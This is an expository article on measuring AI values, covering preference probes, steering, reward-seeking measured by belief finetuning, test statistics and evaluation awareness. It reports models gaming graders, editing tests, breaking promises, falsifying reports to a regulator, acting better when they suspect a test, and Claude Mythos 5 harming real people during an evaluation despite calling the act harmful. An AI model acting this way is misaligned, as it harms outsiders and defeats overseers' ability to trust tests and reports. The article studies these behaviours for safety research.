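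In other models too, a direction that separates cases well may not steer the model well. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B handles conflicting instructions. The direction that best separated the model's responses scored 0.156 on the paper's measure of steering success, while an average of four probes scored 0.530. In Gemma-2-9B, Bianco and Shiller could read pain and pleasure from the first layers, but steering had its largest effect at layer 14.

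### Giving value to meaningless options

Steering can also create a preference between options that had no value before. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) built a direction from passages describing good and bad states, such as contentment and dread. A model then wrote about two places with meaningless labels, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They ran the finished text through the model again, adding the direction only during the passages about one zone. Then they turned the steering off and asked the model to choose between the zones. The text was identical in every condition, so only the stored activations could explain a difference in its choices.

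More positive steering made models more likely to choose the steered zone, robustly so in five of seven models. One of the two exceptions was Gemma-3-27B, whose choices Gilg and colleagues had easily steered with a direction derived from its own choices. Two directions that both seem to represent good and bad may therefore affect the same model differently.

Berg and Kaiser also compared versions of OLMo-2-32B from successive training stages. The direction barely changed after the model's initial training on text. Its effect on choice was small at first and grew mainly during direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Finding a direction for "good" in a network therefore doesn't establish that the network's choices follow it.

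### Removing the direction

Steering shows that changing a quantity is enough to change a choice, but the network may not ordinarily use that quantity to choose. To test this, Gilg and colleagues removed the preference direction from Gemma's activations, leaving everything perpendicular to it unchanged. Gemma's usual choice stayed the same for about 98% to 99% of pairs. When they removed a random direction instead, the usual choice stayed the same for 75% to 96% of pairs.

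Gemma can evidently choose between tasks without this direction. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on many directions, none of which is essential. They also consider that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter, but removing random directions had a larger effect, which fits poorly with that explanation. New probes fitted after removing the original direction predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics but much worse on left-out topics. The original direction is therefore the best one they found for predicting utilities on new topics.

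Removing something a network relies on can greatly change its behavior. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for reasoning, they zeroed the 1% of a layer's activations that the probe relied on most. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tested, while zeroing random activations left it at 74.6%. Expected success isn't the same as preference. Xu and colleagues also warn that some of these activations may just be unusually large, in which case removing them would do damage regardless of what they represent.

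The result on Gemma leaves it uncertain whether the probe can predict behaviour in a new situation. If the model can choose without the preference direction, its choice there could differ from the probe's reading, even though the two agreed in every situation used to fit and test the probe.

### The same tasks under different personas

The hardest test in this work changes the model's persona, the character it adopts by default or because a prompt describes one. Gilg and colleagues fitted their main probe to the default assistant, then used prompts to give Gemma six other personas, which changed its preferences over the same tasks. These personas included a mathematician who dislikes vague tasks, a slacker who avoids effort and an "evil" character who enjoys causing harm.

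They first compared 500 harmful tasks with harmless tasks on the same topics. For each task, they took the probe's reading at the end of a written reply. The table shows the average reading for harmful tasks minus the average for harmless ones.

| Persona | Probe on Gemma's activations | Probe on the text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil | +1.15 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, the probe rated harmful tasks above harmless ones at the end of Gemma's reply, as that persona would. The encoder processed the same conversations, including the persona prompt, but its gap between harmful and harmless tasks narrowed without reversing. This suggests that the reversal reflects how Gemma evaluates the tasks under the persona, and not just the words in the conversation. At the end of the user's message in Gemma, and at both points in Qwen, the probe's gap also narrowed,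 but harmful tasks still scored lower.

Predicting the evil persona's whole ranking was much harder. Its utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the default assistant's, so assuming that the two had the same preferences would be slightly worse than guessing. When the probe fitted to the default assistant was applied to Gemma's activations under the evil persona, its predictions had a correlation of 0.243 with that persona's utilities. Under the same assumption of normal distributions, the probe would order two random tasks correctly about 58% of the time, compared with 83% for new tasks under the default assistant.

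Gilg and colleagues repeated this for every pairing of the seven personas, fitting a probe to one and applying it to another. The probe always did better than assuming that the second persona had the first one's preferences. Across the pairings that left out the default assistant, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.43 with the active persona's utilities and 0.67 with those of the persona used to fit it. The direction responds to what the active persona favours, but the estimates are still closer to the preferences of the persona used to fit the probe.

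A reading taken from the default assistant therefore isn't enough to tell what the same network will prefer in another role. A new reading under the new persona is better, but still rough if the probe has never been fitted to anything similar. Fitting the probe on more personas helps, even with the total number of tasks fixed at 2,000. The average correlation for a persona left out of the fitting rose from 0.49 with one persona in the data to 0.71 with four.

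Steering other personas with the direction worked much better than predicting their choices from it. The direction fitted to the default assistant moved the other personas' chance of choosing the steered task from about 0.05 to about 0.95 on average. Steering could even make the evil persona pick a harmless task over a harmful one, against its prompt, so the direction does not only strengthen obedience to the persona prompt. A direction can thus strongly affect a persona's choices even when it poorly predicts what the persona chooses without steering.

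### Changes that no prompt announces

A persona can also come from further training instead of a prompt. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-122B to behave as a sadist and compared it with the original model. Probes fitted separately to the original and retrained models reached correlations of 0.94 and 0.71. When they applied each probe to the other model, the correlations were −0.10 and 0.05, so almost nothing transferred. But in Llama-3.1-8B, a probe fitted to the ordinary model had some success with all eleven characters that other researchers had trained into the model. The models, characters and training methods all differed, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

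*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason to expect prompted and trained preferences to differ. Han, Lim and colleagues extracted directions for ten human values, such as benevolence and power, once from models' ordinary responses and once from their responses to prompts telling them to prioritise a value. The two sets of directions overlapped, but each had a distinct part. The part found only with prompts strengthened instruction-following in general, even in translation tasks that had little to do with values. A probe tested only on prompted personas may therefore look more reliable than it would be on a model whose preferences changed through training.

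Even an ordinary conversation can change what a direction represents. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a direction in Gemma-3-27B that separated true answers from false ones. When they told the model it was "opposite day" and gave a few examples, the false answers moved to the "true" side. They then fitted a more robust direction by including opposite-day examples in the data. It still reversed during conversations about the model's consciousness or about chakras, but only for questions related to the conversation. Its readings on basic science questions stayed roughly the same.

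Lampinen and colleagues studied truth and ethics, not choices between tasks, but the same problem could affect a preference probe. If an observer checked the probe partway through a conversation using familiar tasks on unrelated subjects, it might still be accurate on those tasks even though its readings on the subject under discussion had reversed. To detect the reversal, the observer would have to let the model choose between options related to the conversation and compare those choices with the probe's readings.

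## Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

Fitted utilities and probes describe a model without changing it, but researchers can also change what a model believes and observe how its behaviour responds. In the medical example, the observer knew what the system preferred but not what it believed about the second drug. If researchers set the belief themselves, a change in behaviour is evidence about what the model prefers.

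Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI used this approach on several language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They wanted to know whether a model works for its users and developers or for its grader, meaning whatever scores its outputs.

### Two policies with the same score

When a grader rewards exactly what users want, a model that tries to help its users and a model that tries to please its grader behave alike in training, much like the honest agent and the evaluation simulator that Friedl and colleagues compared. Højmark and colleagues call the tendency to please the grader reward-seeking, and define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. High reward alone doesn't make a model reward-seeking, because a model can earn it without any notion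 of a grader.

In CoinRun, developers could fix the problem by moving the coin in some training levels. A similar change to the training tasks may fail here, because a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what its grader rewards never scores worse than a model that serves its users. The two models score the same when the grader rewards what users want, and the reward-seeker scores higher when it rewards something else.

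Some models reason openly about graders. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which a training version of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model, was supposed to give a random odd number. A stray block of metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in their reasoning in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. The models must have taken some of those actions without mentioning graders in their reasoning, so reading the reasoning would miss them.

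### Teaching two copies opposite facts

Højmark and colleagues used synthetic document finetuning to change what a model believes its grader rewards. This method trains the model further on invented articles, memos and textbook pages that treat a claim as true. They chose it over simply telling the model in its prompt because a model may disbelieve an odd claim there, or recognise the setup as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants.

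One such claim was that graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, to for-loops. Each claim had about 4,600 documents, or roughly 10 million tokens. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on it, because a model finetuned on such examples could have copied the behaviour without caring about the grader.

Giving a model one new belief isn't enough to show whom it serves. A model that learns that graders prefer comprehensions, and then writes more of them, may also have concluded that users like them. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer, and it spoiled their early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Its behaviour changed by about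 the same amount whichever party the documents described.

Their solution was to put two parties in conflict and train two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and the other learns the reverse. If f is a feature of the code, ¬f is its opposite and R is how often f appears, then

grader gap = R(grader wants f, users want ¬f) − R(grader wants ¬f, users want f)

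Here are some invented rates of comprehensions for three models.

| Model | Grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Grader wants loops, users want comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards the grader | 70% | 40% | +30 points |
| Leans towards users | 35% | 75% | −40 points |
| Keeps its usual style | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Højmark and colleagues use log-odds instead of percentages for most of their averages, because a rate already near 100% can't rise much further. The first model's rates have log-odds of about 0.85 and −0.41, a gap of 1.25. A model that moved only from 96% to 99% would have a slightly larger gap of 1.42.

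Log-odds also connect the measure to Boltzmann-rational choice. Let b be the model's ordinary leaning towards comprehensions, g the weight it gives to the grader's wishes and d the weight it gives to the users'. If these add up, the log-odds of a comprehension are b + g − d in one copy and b − g + d in the other. The gap is 2(g − d), so b cancels out, which is the purpose of using two copies. However, a gap of zero can mean either that the model gives both parties' wishes a lot of weight or that it gives them none.

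### Coding style and broken promises in o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, and set those three against each other. The features were comprehensions, the choice between single and double quotation marks, and two styles of handling errors. With six pairings, three features and two directions, each checkpoint needed 36 finetuned copies.

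The average gap in the grader's favour across 14 sets of coding tasks grew from the early to the late checkpoints in all three pairings that included the grader. The gaps in the other pairings changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python problems but smaller on two of the other sets, where the evidence was mixed.

They then tested honesty instead of coding style. To get permission to work, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish the task without that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, with each rate based on about 300 trials.

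| Checkpoint | Grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late checkpoint mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when this meant being honest against the leadership's supposed wishes. The pattern was the same in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

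The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion left its behaviour roughly unchanged, while learning the opposite made it honest. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much text about honesty makes a model more honest in general. The difference between the two copies' rates is therefore better evidence than either rate alone.

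### Checks on models with known preferences

Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models where they had some idea whom the model served, since nobody knows this in advance for a production model. They finetuned three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short Python problems, every copy's gaps favoured the party it had been trained to please. For example, the copy trained to please graders had an 81-point gap in favour of graders over users on comprehensions.

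On the other three sets of tasks, however, the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the copy's training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the finetuning did move it towards users. This is plausible, but it means that on these tasks the method recovered the direction of the change and not the intended ranking.

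A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. Both had learned to edit the tests that scored them. This behaviour is reward hacking, but it need not come from reward-seeking, because a model could learn to skip difficult tests by habit without considering a grader. On comprehensions, averaged over the three opposing parties, the grader gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had already judged that the training affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

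The documents did not mention editing tests, and the choice between a comprehension and a loop has nothing to do with cheating. A general tendency to do what the grader rewards predicts the larger gap, which a rule such as "edit the test file" could not have predicted. This is the best evidence that the method measures something that carries over to new situations.

### Whether only the belief changed

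A model can learn a fact well enough to answer questions about it and still fail to use it when working on a task. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem early on and changed the standard procedure so that the model would recall the new facts more often, but recall stayed low in some environments.

Poor recall makes a preference look weaker than it is. Suppose a model would write comprehensions 90% of the time when it remembers that the grader rewards them, 10% when it remembers the opposite, and 50% when it remembers neither. If it always remembers, the gap between the two conditions is 80 points. If it remembers in half of its attempts, the rates are 70% and 30%, and the gap is 40 points.

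A constant preference for the grader could also look like a growing one if later checkpoints merely remembered the documents more often. The pairings without the grader don't fully rule this out, because better recall would barely change a gap that was already close to zero. Højmark and colleagues examined this possibility separately, along with the longer reasoning of later checkpoints, and concluded that neither adequately explained the growth.

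Finetuning may also change a model's preferences. The two copies are trained on the same number of documents about graders, so an effect that pushes both equally towards comprehensions cancels out. But if training on thousands of pages about graders makes a model give them more weight, g rises in both copies and the gap grows. The increase between checkpoints is safer evidence than the size of a single gap, provided the documents affect early and late checkpoints similarly. Højmark and colleagues didn't broadly compare the finetuned models with the originals on unrelated prompts, which might have revealed other changes.

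The trend comes from a single training run. In a first attempt to find it elsewhere, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. The effect didn't appear. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked on this model. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous in this way, since they had needed many revisions to get reliable results.

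Anthropic has found related signs with other methods. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor reading the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, steering against the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The steering result suggests that awareness of the grader affected what Fable 5 did, although a model can notice its grader without trying to satisfy it.

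### Why training might spread reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more common and strengthens whatever in the model produced them. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioural selection model starts from this idea and describes an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes their definition of a cognitive pattern as a "computation within the AI that influences the AI's actions". A pattern has influence to the extent that the AI would have acted differently without it, and patterns that lead to more reward gain influence. A wish to help users can gain influence this way, as can a wish for high scores or for something else that high scores would secure.

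The Price equation, best known from evolutionary biology, puts a number on such growth. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) gives it with two terms, one for selection and one for changes in a trait as it passes on. If the trait passes on unchanged, only the first remains:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 for a response that has the trait and 0 for one that lacks it, w is the response's success, and a bar marks an average. Suppose 10% of a model's responses involve reasoning about the grader and receive an average reward of 0.9, while the rest average 0.6. The overall average reward is 0.63 and the covariance is 0.027, so the trait's share rises by 0.027/0.63, or about 4.3 percentage points, to 14.3%. This assumes that responses multiply in proportion to their reward. Some reinforcement learning methods follow similar equations, but in a neural network an update on one task can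 also change how often the trait appears on another.

Apollo Research and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research built Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such pressures in language models (Teun van der Weij et al., December 2026). They tested it in several training setups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

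Simple arithmetic makes the prediction plausible. If 10,000 training episodes are split evenly across 10 environments, the model can practice a trick that works in only one of them for 1,000 episodes. With 1,000 environments, it can practice that trick for only 10. In either case, all 10,000 episodes can strengthen a habit of working out what the grader rewards, as long as practice in one environment helps in the others.

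An earlier toy model, in the essay *Physics of RL*, treats this as a race. Each response either reasons about reward or solves the task directly, and each approach improves the more the model uses it. Let p be the probability of reasoning about reward, with p = σ(z), and let r₁ and r₀ be the average rewards with and without it. The expected reward is pr₁ + (1 − p)r₀, and its slope with respect to z is

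p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

At p = 0.01, the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.01, so training hardly strengthens the habit even if it earns much more reward. Meanwhile the model gets better at solving the task directly, and the advantage r₁ − r₀ may disappear before the habit has spread. But if 100 environments all act on the same z, their effects add up to a factor of about 1, four times the maximum for a single environment. In the essay's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to become dominant, and each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies that number by roughly the same amount.

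The essay calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic, including that learning to solve a task directly never helps a model that reasons about reward. Variety also favours any skill that applies widely, including working out what the user wants. Reward-seeking has an advantage over that skill when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, as with tests a model can cheat, or when the grader is easier to predict than the user. If neither is true and both earn the same reward, the mixture present before training may determine which one wins, as it did in Geodesic's simulations.

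### Approval as a goal or as a means

A model might value its grader's approval for its own sake, or it might value something else and seek approval because a low score would lead its developers to retrain it. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both cases, and the grader gap can't distinguish them, since either kind of model does what it believes the grader rewards.

A model that wants approval as a means and one that wants it for its own sake could behave very differently once nobody is grading. The first has no reason to keep earning approval from graders who can no longer affect what it cares about. The second model's goal doesn't determine what it should do, because there is no approval to get. In the discussion below *Physics of RL*, its author suggests that such a model might consider what a good grader would reward if one existed, and behave perfectly well. It might also try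 to take control of the scoring.

Researchers could try to separate these cases by instilling a different belief, such as that scores no longer lead to retraining, and checking whether the gap closes. The test would require the model to accept that its present answers have no consequences. Højmark and colleagues doubt that finetuning on documents will keep working on more capable models, which may notice that someone has implanted a belief and hide the behaviour that would reveal their preferences.

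## Testing a policy's values and what a pass can guarantee

The simplest way to check a system before use is to run it in many situations and count its failures. This requires no fitted utilities and no access to the network's activations. If the system passes every test, a short calculation gives an upper bound on how often it would fail in use, provided the tests were a fair sample of that use.

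### What a clean record shows

Suppose a policy fails in a share p of situations, and a tester draws n situations independently from the same distribution. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20. With 3,000 trials and no failures, the bound is 0.1%. If the policy failed more often than that, it would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials.

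When the policy is in use, the situations it was tested on may occur in different proportions. If some are up to 50 times as common as in the tests, the failure rate could be up to 50 times as high, because all the failures might occur in those situations. The bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.1% to 5%. The tests give no bound for situations they could not contain.

The trials also have to be independent. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested models for the UK AI Security Institute on simulated cybersecurity tasks in which the models could harm an outsider. Claude Opus 5.5 never attempted the final harmful step in 300 runs, which would give a bound of 1% if the runs were independent. But the 300 runs covered only 100 scenarios, each run three times. If the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, there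 were only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3%.

A test drawn from the wrong distribution can be badly misleading. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) compared models' performance on a random part of the available data with their performance in deployment. The random tests overstated performance by up to 0.41, and how models ranked on them did not predict how they ranked in deployment.

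### Reward functions that satisfy the human

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) ask whether a short test of a robot's values can guarantee more than a count of its failures. If the robot chooses rationally according to a reward function, what a tester learns about that function also applies to states the tester never tried.

Let R be the human's reward function, R′ the robot's, and OPT(R) the set of policies that are optimal under R. The aligned reward set is

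ARS(R) = {R′ : OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R)}

If a robot's reward function is in this set, every policy that is best under that function satisfies the human. Requiring only that the human's favourite policy be among the robot's best would be too weak, because a robot whose reward is zero everywhere rates all policies equally and might follow a terrible one.

Brown and colleagues assume that reward is linear in features that the human and the robot share, so R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ lists the features of a state and w their weights. The value of an action is then linear too. Let Φ(s, a) be the discounted total of each feature that the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the human's best policy. Wherever the human considers a optimal and b worse, the robot's weights w′ should satisfy

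w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

With two features, the weights that satisfy this condition lie on one side of a line through the origin. With more features, the allowed side is called a half-space. The robot's weights must satisfy every such condition, so they must lie in the intersection of all the half-spaces.

Lemma 1 proves that every reward function in this intersection is aligned, so the test will not pass a misaligned robot. If the conditions hold, the human's best policy is also optimal for the robot, and every action that is suboptimal for the human is strictly worse for the robot too. When the human has a single best action in each state, the intersection contains all the aligned reward functions. When the human is indifferent between several actions, some aligned functions lie outside it, so the test may fail an aligned robot.

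For example, a delivery robot crosses a garden, with no discounting. The human gives each square of path a weight of −1 and each square of flower bed a weight of −5.

| Gate | Through the flowers | Around the flowers | Human's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 path, 1 flower bed: −7 | 5 path: −5 | Around |
| South | 2 path, 1 flower bed: −7 | 12 path: −12 | Through |

If the robot's weights are p for path and f for flower bed, the two conditions are:

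North: 5p > 2p + f, or 3p − f > 0

South: 2p + f > 12p, or f − 10p > 0

Adding the inequalities gives −7p > 0, so p must be negative. The penalty for a square of flower bed must then be between 3 and 10 times the penalty for a square of path. On a graph of p against f, these weights form a wedge with its point at the origin. A robot with p = −2 and f = −16 passes, because the ratio is 8. A robot with p = −1 and f = −2 fails at the north gate, and a robot with both weights at zero fails at both gates.

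The guarantee covers only the environment that produced the conditions. At a third gate, where the way around takes 9 squares of path, the human would go through the flowers at a cost of 7, but the robot with a ratio of 8 would go around. A tester who knew about this gate could add its condition and narrow the allowed ratios to between 3 and 7.

### Readable values and black boxes

If the tester can read the robot's weights, one query is enough to check whether they meet the conditions. If the tester can only ask for the rewards of individual states, they can work out k weights from k well-chosen states. The tester can also ask which of two routes the robot prefers. Two such questions are enough in the garden example and were enough in a grid world that Brown and colleagues used as a case study. In their random grid worlds, tests based on weights or route preferences classified every robot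 correctly.

Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observations can certify exact alignment when the policy is a black box, meaning the tester sees only its actions. A policy that sometimes acts badly may happen to act well whenever it is observed. For example, a policy that errs in 0.1% of trials has about a 5% chance of making no errors in 3,000 trials, as the 3/n rule implies. Brown and colleagues also tried methods for choosing the most informative states to test. The best was nearly perfect in small grid worlds, but it offers no guarantee.

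People's values are also often hard to write down. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues built tests from a simulated person's preferences between trajectories. The best tests were 100% accurate, and one needed only six questions. In a pilot, a test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

### Two tests for every environment

Theorem 2 extends the guarantee to all environments with the same states and human reward function, even if actions have different consequences there. The tester first scales the human's reward so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In two specially built environments, the robot can either stay in its current state or gamble between the best state and the worst.

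Suppose a state is worth 0.75 to the human. The gamble has a 70% chance of reaching the best state in the first environment and an 80% chance in the second. If the robot stays in its current state in the first environment but gambles in the second, that state must be worth between 0.70 and 0.80 to it on the same scale. This is the lottery method that placed Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff. Because the robot's full policy shows its choice in every state, two environments are enough for any number of states.

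If the robot's reward for each state is within δ of the human's, the robot loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) in return, measured by the human's reward. The largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), so with δ = 0.05 the robot loses at most 10% of that maximum in any environment. The reward ambiguity that prevented transfer in inverse reinforcement learning does not arise here, because reward depends only on the current state and the tester controls the dynamics.

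This guarantee requires only two tests, but it needs strong assumptions. The robot has to maximise the same reward in every environment and understand how each one works. The proof also divides by the difference between the robot's highest and lowest rewards, so it tacitly assumes that the robot is not indifferent to everything. An indifferent robot could give the right answers in both tests, then do anything and still count as rational.

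Lemma 1 also depends on the robot and the human sharing the same reward features. Suppose the robot's reward includes a third feature, the number of flower-bed squares it crosses while nobody is watching. If someone watches every test, this feature is zero on every test route, so none of the conditions constrain its weight. A robot with a weight of +20 on this feature would pass the test and trample the flowers when alone. Brown and colleagues point out that a neural network can learn complex features, and that robots can sometimes detect when their features fail to explain what a human wants. That helps when the robot lacks one of the human's features, but here the robot has a feature that the human left out.

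Finally, a test that asks a robot for its preferences assumes that it answers honestly, meaning that it would act on the preferences it reports. Current language models don't reliably do this, and nobody can read their values off as a list of weights.

### Training on the test

Developers also use test results to decide what to train on next, which can make a good score less informative. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas that each give a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on several kinds of data and measured how often it then took the unethical option.

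| Added training data | Tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test but not in a separate automated audit. The model trained on advice did best in the audit, and Kutasov and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how little its training data resembled the test. Ethical reasoning in the data can't be the whole explanation, because the larger set of dilemmas contained it too. Answer quality also mattered. Without the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's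 statement of how Claude should behave, the rate on the test was 19% instead of about 1%.

Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, scored close to zero on one of the tests. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

The 3/n rule assumes that the tested situations are representative of use, and they no longer are once the policy has been trained on them. A low failure rate on the test is then weaker evidence about the rest of use than it would have been before that training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that even Opus 4.5's score of 0% does not guarantee safety in all situations.

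### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real people outside the exercise during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. The evaluation allowed internet access and ran without the safeguards Anthropic uses for general release.

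Järviniemi and colleagues then recreated the worst case in simulation. A model on a long task works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. They added as many as 16 clarifications to this summary, indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. They either let the model continue the task or asked it about the situation directly.

As the researchers added clarifications, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly that continuing would harm a real person, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to proceed, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

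Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued under conditions where, when asked, they said that continuing would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, just three models showed a clear gap.

A test that relied on the models' answers would therefore have passed several models that failed when they acted. These models did not necessarily lie. While working on the task, Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, though they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect.

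They also ran the 100 simulated scenarios mentioned earlier. Mythos 5 attempted the final harmful step in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. When Opus 5.5 stopped short, its reasoning was mostly about the limits of the task or the harm, while GPT-5.5's was mostly about practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's perfect score is therefore weaker evidence of a preference against the act than Opus 5.5's, and GPT-5.5 might do worse where the act is easier.

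### Models that recognise a test

The newer Claude models also suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI could not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test.

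Many models can make this distinction when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models judge whether records of AI conversations and tasks came from tests or real use. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test record as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best.

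Recognising a test doesn't always change behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. Järviniemi and colleagues, by contrast, found that models that suspected an alignment test generally held back. The effect may depend on the model and the task, so a tester would have to measure it in each case. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often.

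If a model recognises 90% of 3,000 tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 300 show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. The 3/n bound for such situations is then 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises every test, there is no bound. Counting how often a model mentions being tested may understate the true share, because it can recognise a test without saying so.

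A model may also behave worse in a test because it thinks nothing there is real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had also called real people simulated. A failure therefore counts against a model even if it suspected a simulation, but a pass is weak evidence if the model suspected a test.

### A preference in a written safety argument

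Developers increasingly justify releasing a system with a safety case, a written argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Li and colleagues note that evaluations supply most of the evidence. A preference representation could add predictions about choices too rare to measure directly.

Suppose a coding agent can't finish a task within its limits, and can either report this, finish by breaking a minor rule, or finish by harming an outsider. Offered two options at a time, it reports the problem rather than break the rule in 97% of trials, and breaks the rule rather than harm the outsider in 97%. In the Boltzmann model, each result corresponds to a difference in value of about 3.5. These differences add up to 7, so the agent would be expected to choose harm over reporting the problem in about 0.1% of trials. A tester would need about 3,000 trials with no harmful choice to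 establish a rate that low directly, but a few hundred trials of each of the first two comparisons would give a rough estimate.

In the safety case, the developers would claim that in about 0.1% of cases where the agent can't finish a task within its limits, it harms an outsider instead of reporting the problem. To extend this claim from the tests to actual use, they have to assume that the same values govern the agent's behavior in both. They can divide this assumption into narrower ones and state in advance which observations would defeat each.

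| Assumption | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|
| Differences in value add up, even for very rare choices | Two harmful choices in 100 new trials, which would have about a 0.5% chance if the claim were true |
| Belief in being tested does not affect the choice | The rate rises when researchers convince the agent that the situation is real |
| The agent recognises outsiders in use as well as it did in the tests | It treats real people as part of an exercise |
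| Preferences it reports match its actions, if any of the evidence comes from its answers | It does what it called harmful when asked |

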